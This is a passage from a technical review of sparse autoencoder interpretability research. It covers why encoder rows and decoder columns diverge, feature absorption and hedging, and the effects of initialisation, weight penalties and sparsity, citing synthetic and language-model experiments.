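The inverse covariance shrinks the row in directions where activations vary a lot, because other features interfere most there. The row is parallel to v only if v is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying by Σ changes v's length but not its direction.

For example, let Σ be diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and let v = (1, 1)/√2. Then Σ⁻¹v is proportional to (1/9, 1), which is at an angle of 39° to v (cosine 0.78). The encoder row relies mostly on the second coordinate, where there is less interference with the feature. The perpendicular row for two co-occurring features is a special case of this formula.

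With a unit decoder column, the alignment score of this best row is var(a) vᵀΣ⁻¹v, the share of the feature's variance that the linear readout explains. If the activations consist only of features, these shares add up to the number of dimensions. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the average share is therefore one eighth, so a linear readout would miss most of a typical feature's variance. The ReLU and the bias have to compensate by keeping the latent at zero on most inputs. The latent's size then needs to be accurate only on the inputs where it fires, so the covariance of those inputs also matters. Σ⁻¹v is therefore a guide to the direction of the tilt, but it gives the exact size only for a linear readout.

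Whitening replaces x with Σ^(−1/2)x, which makes the covariance the identity. Every direction is an eigenvector of the identity, so the best linear readout of each feature is parallel to its whitened direction, however many features there are. Whitening should therefore raise the encoder–decoder cosine.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For ReLU SAEs, whitening raised the average accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent from 0.757 to 0.812, but lowered the explained variance from 0.813 to 0.772. TopK SAEs changed by similar amounts. They also scanned every pair of readout directions in a simulation with two sparse features, and found that the directions with the sparsest outputs were the ones that best recovered the features only after whitening.

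The simulation fits the prediction, since whitening makes two uncorrelated features perpendicular. But neither benchmark score measures the angle between encoder and decoder. Sarawatula and Klindt also computed the training error after undoing the whitening, so errors in high-variance directions still add the most to it. A direct test would compare the encoder-decoder cosines of SAEs trained with and without whitening, each measured in the coordinates it was trained in.

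The encoder and decoder directions match in whitened coordinates, but converting them back to the model's own activation space gives an encoder row proportional to Σ⁻¹v and a decoder column proportional to v, as before. The cosine between them therefore depends on the coordinates, even though the SAE computes the same function in both coordinate systems.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists found the same mismatch when decoding brain activity from many sensors. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the sensors, and a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the sensors. A filter can put a large weight on a sensor that records only noise.

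Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus electrical hum, and a second sensor records the hum alone. The signal's pattern is (1, 0), because the signal reaches only the first sensor. The filter that recovers the signal is (1, −1), because subtracting the second sensor's reading removes the hum. The hum acts as a second feature along (1, 1), so the pattern and the filter are 45° apart, as in the earlier linear autoencoder with decoder columns (1, 0) and (1, 1).

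An encoder row is a filter and a decoder column is a pattern. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* converts a filter w to a pattern a with Haufe and colleagues' formula, a = Σw. This is the inverse of the regression formula above, up to a constant factor.

The conversion suggests a way to test whether the covariance explains the tilt in a trained SAE. If it does, multiplying each encoder row by Σ should raise its cosine with the corresponding decoder column. In the example with variances 9 and 1, the cosine would rise from 0.78 to 1. The result is harder to interpret when features are correlated, because Σe then also contains the directions of features that tend to occur with the latent's own feature.

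### Why one encoder row is not enough

Classical sparse coding has no encoder. It solves an optimisation problem for every activation to find the sparse code that best balances reconstruction error against the L1 penalty. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the form of the solution. For decoder columns of length one, and leaving out the terms that centre the data, it is

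zᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ·x − λ − Iᵢ)

where Iᵢ is the sum of (vᵢ·vⱼ)zⱼ over all the other latents j. The weights on x are the decoder column itself, so this ideal code uses a perfectly aligned encoder. The term Iᵢ, called lateral inhibition, corrects for overlap by subtracting what the other active latents contribute along vᵢ.

A standard SAE has no connections between latents, so its encoder rows have to make this correction. For two active features and λ = 0, the equations are z₁ = v₁·x − z₂ cos θ and z₂ = v₂·x − z₁ cos θ. Solving them gives

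z₁ = (v₁ − v₂ cos θ)·x / sin²θ

which is the perpendicular row from before. The tilt away from the decoder column is therefore the lateral inhibition, folded into the encoder.

A single row can account for the inhibition only if the same correction works for every input on which the latent fires. Consider three features in a plane, 120° apart, that occur in pairs. Row e₁ must be perpendicular to v₂ when features 1 and 2 are active, and to v₃ when features 1 and 3 are active. Only the zero row in the plane is perpendicular to both. An exact sparse code still exists for every activation, because every point in the plane lies between two of the three directions or on one of them.

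O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove the general version. They consider N features in M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and allow at least two features to be active at once. They also assume that the feature directions are spread out well enough for an ideal algorithm to recover the sizes. Their proof shows that an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU still cannot do so for every input:

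1. Take N inputs that each contain one feature, and put the encoder's values before the ReLU in an N × N table. Exact recovery needs the correct sizes on the diagonal and values of zero or less everywhere else.
2. Add two of these inputs together. Each of the two latents must fire exactly as strongly as before. Because the map is linear, the entries where one feature affects the other's latent must be exactly zero.
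3. Repeating this for every pair makes all off-diagonal entries zero, so each encoder row is perpendicular to every feature except its own. The table then has rank N. But the inputs have only M dimensions, so its rank can be at most M, which is a contradiction.

They call this shortfall the amortisation gap, because an SAE applies one learned function to every input instead of running a separate optimisation for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that closing the gap requires an encoder that is expressive enough and trained well enough, so incomplete training can widen it.

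The theorem is a worst-case result. It implies that there are sparse codes no such encoder can recover, but not that they are common. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that ReLU encoders recover most randomly drawn codes if the encoders' weights start near the true dictionary.

The gap was noticeable in their synthetic experiments, which used 16 features in 8 dimensions with three active at a time. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer produced codes whose correlation with the true codes was nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder's. Optimising the code separately for each input did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the SAE learned one about 10% worse than sparse coding or the hidden-layer encoder did. So a limited encoder can also move the decoder away from the true features. The examples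 above exclude this effect by assuming that the decoder matches those features.

On the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, the hidden-layer encoder reduced the normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055. Its latents scored a median of 0.83 on an automated interpretability test, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE, but 22% of them were dead, compared with 11% for the SAE. Per-input sparse coding had a higher error than the SAE on the same activations, at 0.070, which O'Neill and colleagues suspect is due to poor tuning.

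### When a standard SAE can reach the ideal dictionary

In some recovery theorems, the ideal encoder is the transposed decoder. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study features so sparse that an activation almost never contains more than one. If no two feature directions have a positive dot product, an SAE minimises the loss when its decoder columns are the true features and its encoder is the decoder's transpose. They prove that this is the only minimum, apart from the order of the latents, when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

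The theorem applies to an SAE with tied weights and no biases, so it does not establish whether the encoder and decoder of an untied SAE would become aligned. The loss does not require alignment. For example, to exactly reconstruct three features that are 120° apart and occur one at a time, each latent's encoder row must have a dot product of 1 with its own feature and zero or less with the others. Any direction within 30° of the decoder column can satisfy this, so the cosine between the encoder row and decoder column can be anywhere from 0.87 to 1.

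When features co-occur, the aligned encoder loses information. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the same three features have sizes 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the latents fire at 0.3, 0 and 0. Only part of this error comes from the encoder. Because the three directions add up to zero, sizes of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, and no method could tell the two cases apart. An ideal sparse coder without an L1 penalty would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the encoder's error is the difference between those values and the latents' 0.3, 0 and 0.

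The condition on dot products is also restrictive. Dorrell notes that at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have non-positive dot products with one another, so the limit in 512 dimensions is 1,024 directions. Many SAEs have far more latents than that. Sparsity seems to help even where the theorem does not apply. Cui and colleagues tested 200 synthetic features in 20 dimensions, five times the limit, and found that each latent responded to fewer features as the features became sparser.

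Dorrell concludes that a standard SAE produces the ideal codes when the decoder columns are perpendicular, and that an untied encoder can also do so when the dot products between columns are non-positive. Otherwise, a gap generally remains between the SAE's codes and the ideal ones. The 120° example shows that non-positive dot products are not enough once features occur in pairs.

Co-occurrence also affects which decoder is optimal. Dorrell derives a condition that any two latents in an optimal dictionary must satisfy. When latent 1 is silent, latent 2's firing strength must sometimes be at or below a threshold and sometimes at or above it. The threshold is 1 − cos θ times latent 2's average firing strength over all inputs, where θ is the angle between the two decoder columns. At 60°, the threshold is half that average.

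Two features can easily meet the condition if they are sometimes both absent and sometimes occur separately. But if a specific feature occurs only with a general one, its latent never fires without the general latent, and the condition fails at every angle except zero. The ideal dictionary then cannot contain both features unchanged, and absorption is one way it can change them. In such cases, the true feature directions are the wrong decoder to use when deriving the best encoder.

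Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text similar to its training data. Violations did appear when the same SAE processed code or French and German Wikipedia. The lack of violations on the first kind of text is only weak evidence that the dictionary is optimal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and latents that sometimes fire strongly on their own satisfy it almost automatically.

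*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that the decoders and codes of two separately trained SAEs nearly match, apart from order and sign, if three conditions hold. Both SAEs must reconstruct almost every input well, the decoder columns active on any two inputs must be close to perpendicular, and the features must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The theorem does not constrain the angle between an encoder row and its own decoder column.

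It does require an encoder good enough to achieve a low error. Nelson and colleagues therefore replaced the single-pass encoder with one that takes five steps, each feeding the current code back through a learned matrix so that the latents can inhibit one another. They tested it on synthetic activations with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, using SAEs whose codes could be negative. The reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001, and the overlap between the sets of latents that two runs activated on the same input rose from 0.49 to nearly 1. A per-input solver using the single-pass SAEs' dictionaries reached an overlap of 0.91, which shows that those dictionaries were already good and that most of the disagreement came from the encoder.

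On activations from Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder again lowered the error, from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between runs fell from 0.53 to 0.38 and the average cosine between matched decoder columns fell from 0.86 to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower similarity between runs to optimisation difficulties rather than to a limit of the encoder. Another possibility is that real activations are not sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, in which case there may be no single ideal dictionary for the runs to converge to.

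## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a language model, so researchers can compare an encoder row with its decoder column but not with the true direction. In experiments on synthetic data, researchers choose unit vectors as the features and add a random subset of them together to make each training activation. After training, they can compare both the encoder row and the decoder column with the true direction. This matters because the two vectors can agree on a wrong direction, or disagree because only one of them is wrong.

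### A parent feature and its child

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an untied SAE with four latents on synthetic activations made from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Each feature had size 1 when active. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 were active on 5% each. They trained the SAE on 100 million activations, with an L1 coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

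When the features were active independently, the SAE learned one latent per feature. The decoder columns matched the true directions, and each encoder row separated its own feature from the others. Theory predicts this for perpendicular features. Chanin and colleagues do not report how they initialised the SAE's weights, so we cannot tell whether each latent's encoder and decoder vectors started apart.

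They then changed the data so that feature 1 could be active only when feature 0 was, while keeping feature 1 active on 5% of inputs. This made feature 0 the parent of feature 1, just as "starts with S" is a parent of "short". Dorrell's condition implies that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both features unchanged here, and the trained SAE's dictionary did not. The parent's latent kept the correct decoder column, but its encoder row gained a negative component along the child's direction, so the latent no longer fired when the child was present. The child's latent still detected the child, but its decoder column became a mixture of the parent and child directions. The latents for features 2 and 3 stayed correct.

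Chanin and colleagues found the same behaviour, called absorption, in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A latent that fires on words starting with S does not fire on "short", and a latent for that one word fires instead.

### The arithmetic of absorption

Let p be the parent's direction and c the child's, perpendicular and of length one. Ignoring the other features, the only non-zero inputs are p and p + c. The absorbing solution needs no biases:

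| | Encoder row | Decoder column | Fires on p | Fires on p + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | p − c | p | 1 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | c | p + c | 0 | 1 |

When the input is p, latent 1 has activation (p − c)·p = 1 and the decoder returns exactly p. When the input is p + c, latent 1 has activation (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, latent 2 has activation 1, and the decoder returns exactly p + c.

Each encoder row is 45° from its decoder column, a cosine of 0.71. But both alignment scores are exactly 1, because (p − c)·p = 1 and c·(p + c) = 1. The score therefore cannot detect absorption. The own-partner rate cannot detect it either, because each encoder row is perpendicular to the other latent's decoder column and both latents count as hits.

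To prove that absorption lowers the loss, Chanin and colleagues vary a parameter δ from 0, the correct solution, to 1, the absorbing one. The encoder rows are p − δc and c, and the decoder columns are p and c + δp. On p + c the latents fire at 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns (1 − δ)p + c + δp = p + c. As δ rises, the reconstruction stays the same and the L1 penalty falls. In the toy data the parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, so the average total firing strength falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The cosine between encoder and decoder directions is 1/√(1 + δ²) for both latents, and it falls from 1 to 0.71.

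Part of this reduction comes from latent 2's long decoder column, but absorption still lowers the total activation if the SAE keeps its decoder columns at length one. Latent 2 then has to fire at 1.41 on p + c, compared with a total of 2 without absorption. An L2 penalty on the weights instead favors δ = 0, where the pairs are aligned, because the squared weights in this family of solutions add up to 4 + 2δ².

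The absorbing SAE has the same matrices as the earlier linear autoencoder with decoder columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the true features were (1, 0) and (1, 1), this SAE would represent both correctly. The weights alone are therefore not enough to tell absorption from a good encoder for two overlapping features. When feature sizes are fixed, the data are not enough either, because p and p + c could equally be two features 45° apart that never occur together. The absorbing SAE counts as wrong only because the experimenter built the data from p and c.

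### Why tied weights exclude it

To fire on p but not on p + c, latent 1 needs an encoder row with a negative component along c, whatever its bias. Tying the weights gives its decoder column the same negative component. On p alone, latent 1 would then subtract some of c from the reconstruction, even though c is not in the input, and latent 2 would have to fire to cancel the error.

Without biases, the nearest tied solution has the directions (p − c)/√2 and (p + c)/√2. It reconstructs both inputs perfectly. Only latent 2 fires on p + c, but both latents fire on p, at 0.71 each. With the toy probabilities, the average total firing strength is 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the true features, so the true features have the lower L1 penalty. This reverses if the child is present in more than about 41% of the inputs that contain the parent. A tied SAE could then lower its loss by learning two wrong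 directions, each with an encoder–decoder cosine of exactly 1.

In the four-feature data, the child is active on only 20% of the inputs where the parent is active. Tying the weights in companion runs removed the absorption, and the encoder and decoder both matched the true features. Further runs added superposition by placing ten features in nine dimensions, so every pair had a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value. The parent was active on 25% of inputs and the other nine features on 5% each, and the L1 coefficient was 0.03, a thousand times larger than before. An untied SAE absorbed the parent again. A tied SAE recovered all ten directions but no longer reconstructed its inputs perfectly, because the features overlap and a tied encoder row cannot tilt away from the other features.

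### Partial absorption

Real features vary in strength, so Chanin and colleagues also varied the parent's strength around 1. When parent and child both had strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 rather than 0. It fired at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9 and not at all when it was 0.75. The child's latent fired at about 1.27 in all three cases.

These numbers fit the formula above with δ = 0.78 and decoder columns of length one. The parent's latent fires at the parent's size minus 0.78, and the child's at √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27. Both cosines would then be about 0.79. Full absorption would do worse because the child's latent always adds the same amount of the parent direction. The parent's latent can add more when the parent is strong, but it cannot remove the excess when the parent is weak.

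In another run, the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent fired at 1 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when both were active. If its decoder column is still p, the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is about 0.95. A latent can therefore fire a third more weakly on some inputs even though these vectors are almost parallel. In a companion run, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 stopped the parent's latent from firing at all when both were active.

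Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest firing strengths across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. They used 12 perpendicular features and an average of two active latents per input. The parent was active on 40% of inputs, and the child on 60% of those. Covering p + c with one latent frees a place for another feature, which reduces the reconstruction error.

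### Too few latents: feature hedging

In absorption, every feature has a latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs that have fewer latents than there are features. Their simplest case has two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and a single latent. Feature 1 is active on 25% of inputs, and the latent could represent it and ignore feature 2. Whether it does so depends on how the features occur together:

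| Relation between the features | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is not | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, if the L1 penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

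In the parent-and-child case, the latent's cosine with feature 2 was about a quarter of its cosine with feature 1, in both the encoder and the decoder. Both vectors were therefore tilted about 14° from feature 1 toward feature 2. Their cosine with each other was close to 1, even though neither matched the true direction.

A linear calculation gives the same pattern. The best single direction for reconstructing data around its mean is the top principal component. This component is tilted 14° from feature 1 towards feature 2 when the features have the parent-and-child probabilities. It matches feature 1 exactly when the features are independent, and tilts away from feature 2 when they are negatively correlated.

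Hedging thus comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity. Chanin and colleagues checked this by computing the loss of a tied one-latent SAE for a range of mixtures of a parent and its child. The loss was always lowest at a mixture, with or without an L1 penalty. In the trained SAEs, a stronger penalty prevented hedging only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, mixing feature 2 into the encoder makes the latent fire on inputs that contain feature 2 alone, which reduces sparsity. A child never appears without its parent, so mixing it in does not reduce sparsity.

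Adding a second latent to the SAE corrects the encoder and decoder directions when the features are correlated but not hierarchical. With a parent and child feature, the second latent replaces hedging with absorption, so the encoder and decoder, which had the same error, now have different errors. A wider SAE could therefore have a lower average cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions without representing the parent any worse.

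The two errors can also cancel in the encoder, because hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the parent's row and absorption adds a negative amount. The hedging study shows this in a Matryoshka SAE, whose loss also requires the first few latents (the inner group) to reconstruct the input on their own. The data had one parent, active on 25% of inputs, and three children, each active on 15% of the inputs where the parent was active. The inner group contained only the parent's latent. The parent's encoder row contained positive amounts of the children when the inner group's loss dominated, and negative amounts when that loss had zero weight. At a weight of 0.25, the two errors roughly cancelled and the SAE came close to the true features.

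### Too few active latents: the wrong sparsity level

An SAE can have enough latents but too low an L0, the average number of latents that fire per input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active per input on average, and feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the true features.

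A second SAE started at the true solution, with its encoder equal to the decoder's transpose and its L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the decoder columns for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, or a negative one when the correlations were negative.

A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. The SAE again learned the true features when its L0 was 11. At an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent mixed several features. Mixing features lowers the loss when the L0 is too small. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, whereas one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the true features.

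Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true directions are not a local minimum when L0 is too low. Suppose features i and j are both active but only latent i is allowed to fire. Adding a small amount ε of feature j to latent i recovers part of the missing feature, which reduces the error in proportion to ε. On inputs where the addition does harm, the error grows only in proportion to ε², so the gain is larger than the harm when ε is small enough.

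Feature sizes in the proof are always positive, so it accounts for the positive mixing in the experiment but not for the negative components. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the sign reverses for negatively correlated features. A more likely reason is the decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out. If the bias adds an average amount of feature 0 to every reconstruction, a latent that tends to fire when feature 0 is absent can reduce the error by subtracting some of it.

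Their plots compare only decoder columns with the true features, so they do not show whether the encoder rows moved in the same way. The theorem is more informative because it assumes tied weights, so the encoder and decoder have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 throughout, and the loss still pulls both towards a mixture.

### What toy data leave open

Only synthetic models let us compute how well an SAE recovers the true features, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out. Whether the same errors are common in language models depends on how closely real activations resemble the toy data. The toy data's parent-and-child structure probably does resemble them, and *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) treats it as the realistic case.

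A bigger concern is that most of these experiments use perpendicular features, for which a correct encoder does not need to tilt away from the decoder. The features in the ten-feature data do overlap, but every pair overlaps about equally, so no feature has a close neighbour that its encoder row needs to tilt away from. In a real SAE, a cosine of 0.71 between encoder and decoder could reflect absorption or a correct adjustment for overlap, and Chanin and colleagues caution that the asymmetry may have other causes. The success of tied weights in the toy data also may not carry over to real models. Brzozowski and Chung found that tying reduced the number of dead latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B but worsened the reconstruction.

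Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe earlier synthetic data as too small and unrealistic, and introduce *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features are correlated and differ in frequency, and 10,880 of them belong to 128 trees of parents and children. They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, and none recovered the features perfectly. One type, matching pursuit, has no separate encoder and instead selects latents one at a time by the dot product between their decoder columns and the part of the input not yet reconstructed. It reconstructed the activations well without learning the true features, so using the same vector to detect and reconstruct a feature did not guarantee that the vector had the correct direction.

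The benchmark's score for recovered directions matches decoder columns to true features and does not use encoder rows. In the absorbing solution above, latent 1 would score perfectly because its decoder column is p, even though it does not fire on any input that contains the child. A separate score for firing accuracy would count those failures, but it also depends on the bias and the threshold. Neither score measures the angle between an encoder row and the true feature, although the benchmark provides the directions needed to compute it.

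## Experiments that change the initialisation, the weight penalty or the constraint

Jedryszek and Crook ran the closest published test of whether the encoder and decoder converge from unrelated starting directions. They trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on 784-pixel MNIST images, using an L1 penalty on the activations. They then added a second penalty, either L1 or L2, on the weights.

### Independent starts on MNIST

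With independent initialisation and an L2 weight penalty of 10⁻³, a small core of latents had closely aligned encoder and decoder vectors, while the rest had low cosines between the two. Jedryszek and Crook report this split only for the L2 penalty, not for the runs with an L1 weight penalty or none. The core's encoder rows and decoder columns showed clean strokes and curves when drawn as images. In the SAE without a weight penalty, even the latents with the highest cosines looked noisy.

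The useful pairs converged more than the small size of the core suggests. Jedryszek and Crook reconstructed 250 images with the 250 highest-cosine latents, with 250 random latents, and with all latents except the top 250. In the L2 SAE, a few high-cosine latents accounted for most of the reconstruction. Many of the others may have stopped firing early. The weight penalty provides the only gradient for a latent that never fires. Under plain gradient descent, this penalty shrinks the encoder and decoder vectors without changing their directions, so a cosine that starts near zero stays there.

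The noise in the unpenalised SAE probably comes from pixels near the border of the images, many of which are black in almost every digit. In these unused directions the encoder keeps its initial noise while the decoder loses it, as the theory predicts. A low cosine on MNIST may therefore be partly due to leftover encoder noise that has nothing to do with the feature. Computing the cosine over only the pixels that vary would show how much this noise lowers it.

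Jedryszek and Crook then compared SAEs trained with three random seeds and a weaker L2 penalty of 10⁻⁵. In the table below, a latent has a "decoder match" if its decoder column has an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7 with some decoder column in another run. It is "shared" if it meets their stricter criterion, which also involves the encoder.

| Initialisation | Weight penalty | Decoder match | Shared, all latents | Shared, "alive" latents |
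|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | L1 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Independent | L2 | 7.4% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Transposed, unit-length columns | None | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Transposed, unit-length columns | L1 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Transposed, unit-length columns | L2 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

Without a weight penalty, nearly half the latents in the transposed runs had a decoder match, but only 1.7% were shared. If every encoder row had stayed parallel to its decoder column, the encoder and decoder matchings would have been identical, and the two percentages would have differed only because the shared count requires one-to-one pairs. That requirement probably has little effect, because in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one pairing gave average cosines only slightly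 below the unrestricted maximum, though they tested this on a language model.

Many encoder rows therefore probably moved away from decoder columns they had started exactly parallel to. Leftover noise would produce this pattern, because it differs between seeds and persists only in the encoder. It would also explain why either weight penalty, which removes the noise, raised the shared fraction so much.

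The last column is hard to interpret because "alive" means an encoder–decoder cosine above 0.1, which raises any average cosine over alive latents by construction. The filter can also discard latents that two runs share. In the independent runs with an L1 weight penalty, 3.2% of all latents were shared but only 0.6% of the alive ones. If the MNIST table uses the same cut-off as the language-model analysis, at least four fifths of the shared latents had an encoder–decoder cosine below 0.1. They may be collapsed latents whose tiny remaining weights point the same way in every run. Still, a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can each match across two runs without matching each other.

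In the transposed L2 runs, 12.5% of all latents and 22.5% of alive ones were shared, so by the same arithmetic at most 56% were alive. The remaining latents, at least 44%, started with a cosine of exactly 1 and either ended with a cosine below 0.1 or shrank to zero.

The cause of the largest difference, the rise in decoder matches from 3.6% to 48.3%, is also unclear. Jedryszek and Crook's row labels and text apply the unit-length constraint only to the runs with transposed initialisation, although their caption mentions it for the whole table. If the labels are right, they didn't test independent initialisation with fixed column lengths or transposed initialisation with free column lengths, so the rise could come from the initialisation, the constraint or both.

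### Pythia-70M with an L2 penalty

Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 3 of the language model Pythia-70M. They varied k from 40 to 320 and the weight penalty from 0 to 10⁻⁴, and they used transposed initialisation and unit-length decoder columns throughout.

The effect of the L2 penalty depended on the activation function. In TopK SAEs, it left a cluster of high-cosine latents and eliminated about 90% of the dictionary. In BatchTopK SAEs, it shifted the whole distribution towards lower cosines without producing a separate cluster.

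Every cosine in these runs began at 1, so the TopK cluster is not evidence of convergence. Training must have produced the lower cosines in BatchTopK. These lower cosines conflict with a simple extension of the Transpose Theorem, in which a weight penalty pulls the encoder and decoder vectors together. However, the published distributions compare the best-scoring penalised SAE of each type with an unpenalised one at the same k, so the penalty strength may differ between the two types.

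The optimiser may explain both the collapse and the lower cosines. Adam rescales gradients, so a weight whose only gradient comes from the penalty shrinks by about one learning rate per step, almost regardless of how small the penalty is. A typical entry of a unit-length encoder row in 512 dimensions is 0.044, which reaches zero in about 150 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Plain gradient descent would need millions of steps. Under Adam, a latent that stops firing can therefore lose its encoder row before it fires again, unless an auxiliary loss revives it. Small entries reach zero first, so the row also turns away from its decoder column as it shrinks.

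In the TopK runs, the L2 penalty raised the fraction of alive latents shared across seeds from under 2% to about 35%, and their average highest cosine from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. The number of shared latents changed much less, from fewer than 330 of the original 16,384 to about 350 to 600 of the 1,000 to 1,700 that survived.

A smaller dictionary might have raised the agreement by itself. Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M that SAEs agree more across seeds when they have fewer latents, have fewer active latents or train for longer. Jedryszek and Crook therefore propose comparing their penalised SAEs with smaller unpenalised ones that have the same number of alive latents. Until someone runs that comparison, the cross-seed result does not show that alignment makes features reproducible.

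The same uncertainty affects Jedryszek and Crook's steering result at k = 40. They added a latent's decoder column to the residual stream while Pythia generated text, then used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the text had moved towards the latent's concept. GPT-5.1 judged that it had in 57 of 900 samples (6.3%) without the penalty and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it. They attribute the gain at this k mainly to the removal of weak or redundant latents. The surviving decoder columns were no closer to perpendicular to one another than the alive columns of the unpenalised SAE.

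### Why most recipes start from the transpose

Transposed initialisation remains common in new work. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) initialises the encoder randomly and the decoder as the encoder's normalised transpose. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026), which applies SAEs to music models, initialises the decoder randomly and copies its transpose into the encoder.

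Researchers initialise each latent's encoder and decoder vectors in the same direction mainly because Gao and colleagues reported that this gave fewer dead latents and lower reconstruction error. In their tests on GPT-2 Small, matching the directions lowered the error. Their rule for setting the initial length of the encoder rows made no difference once the directions matched.

The gradient equations may explain why matching directions keep latents alive. While the error still resembles the input x, gradient descent changes the encoder row in proportion to (v·x)x on each input that activates the latent, where v is the latent's decoder direction. With independent initialisation, v·x is negative about half the time. When it is negative, the update moves the encoder row away from x, so the latent fires less strongly on x the next time. With transposed initialisation and no biases, v·x is positive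 whenever the latent fires, so the first updates strengthen the response.

Gao and colleagues also point out that a TopK SAE with infinitely many latents is already optimal at their initialisation. Every possible input has some random direction close to it, and a latent whose encoder and decoder both point along that direction can reproduce the input. Real SAEs are far from this limit, but in the limiting case alignment is perfect and error is zero before any learning. Finding perfect alignment and zero error in an SAE therefore does not establish that training discovered features.

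Methods other than transposed initialisation can also prevent dead latents. Anthropic's 2024 recipe left fewer than 1% of latents dead, but it changed several choices besides the initialisation, and the team did not test each one separately. In the 2025 recipe, Anthropic sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start, and adds a small penalty for latents that stay inactive. The team considers the biases important for avoiding dead latents and calls the penalty extremely helpful. Both measures also apply when the recipe initialises the encoder and decoder independently, so a test with independent initialisation need not lose most of its latents.

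Neither recipe uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step much as an L2 penalty does. The Transpose Theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the encoder and decoder to stay aligned after they are initialised as transposes.

### How much of the starting direction survives

Initialising the encoder and decoder as transposes of each other matters less if training turns both sets of vectors far from their starting directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B and compared each decoder column with its random starting direction. After 5% of the training steps, most columns had barely turned, although the explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. After 10%, the cosines with the starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8.

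Korznikov and colleagues then restricted how far the decoder columns could move, projecting a column back to the limit whenever its cosine with its initial direction fell below 0.8. A BatchTopK SAE with 73,728 latents still explained 0.785 of the variance with this restriction, compared with 0.852 without it. Good reconstruction therefore does not require the decoder to move far, although the early snapshots do not show where unrestricted columns end up.

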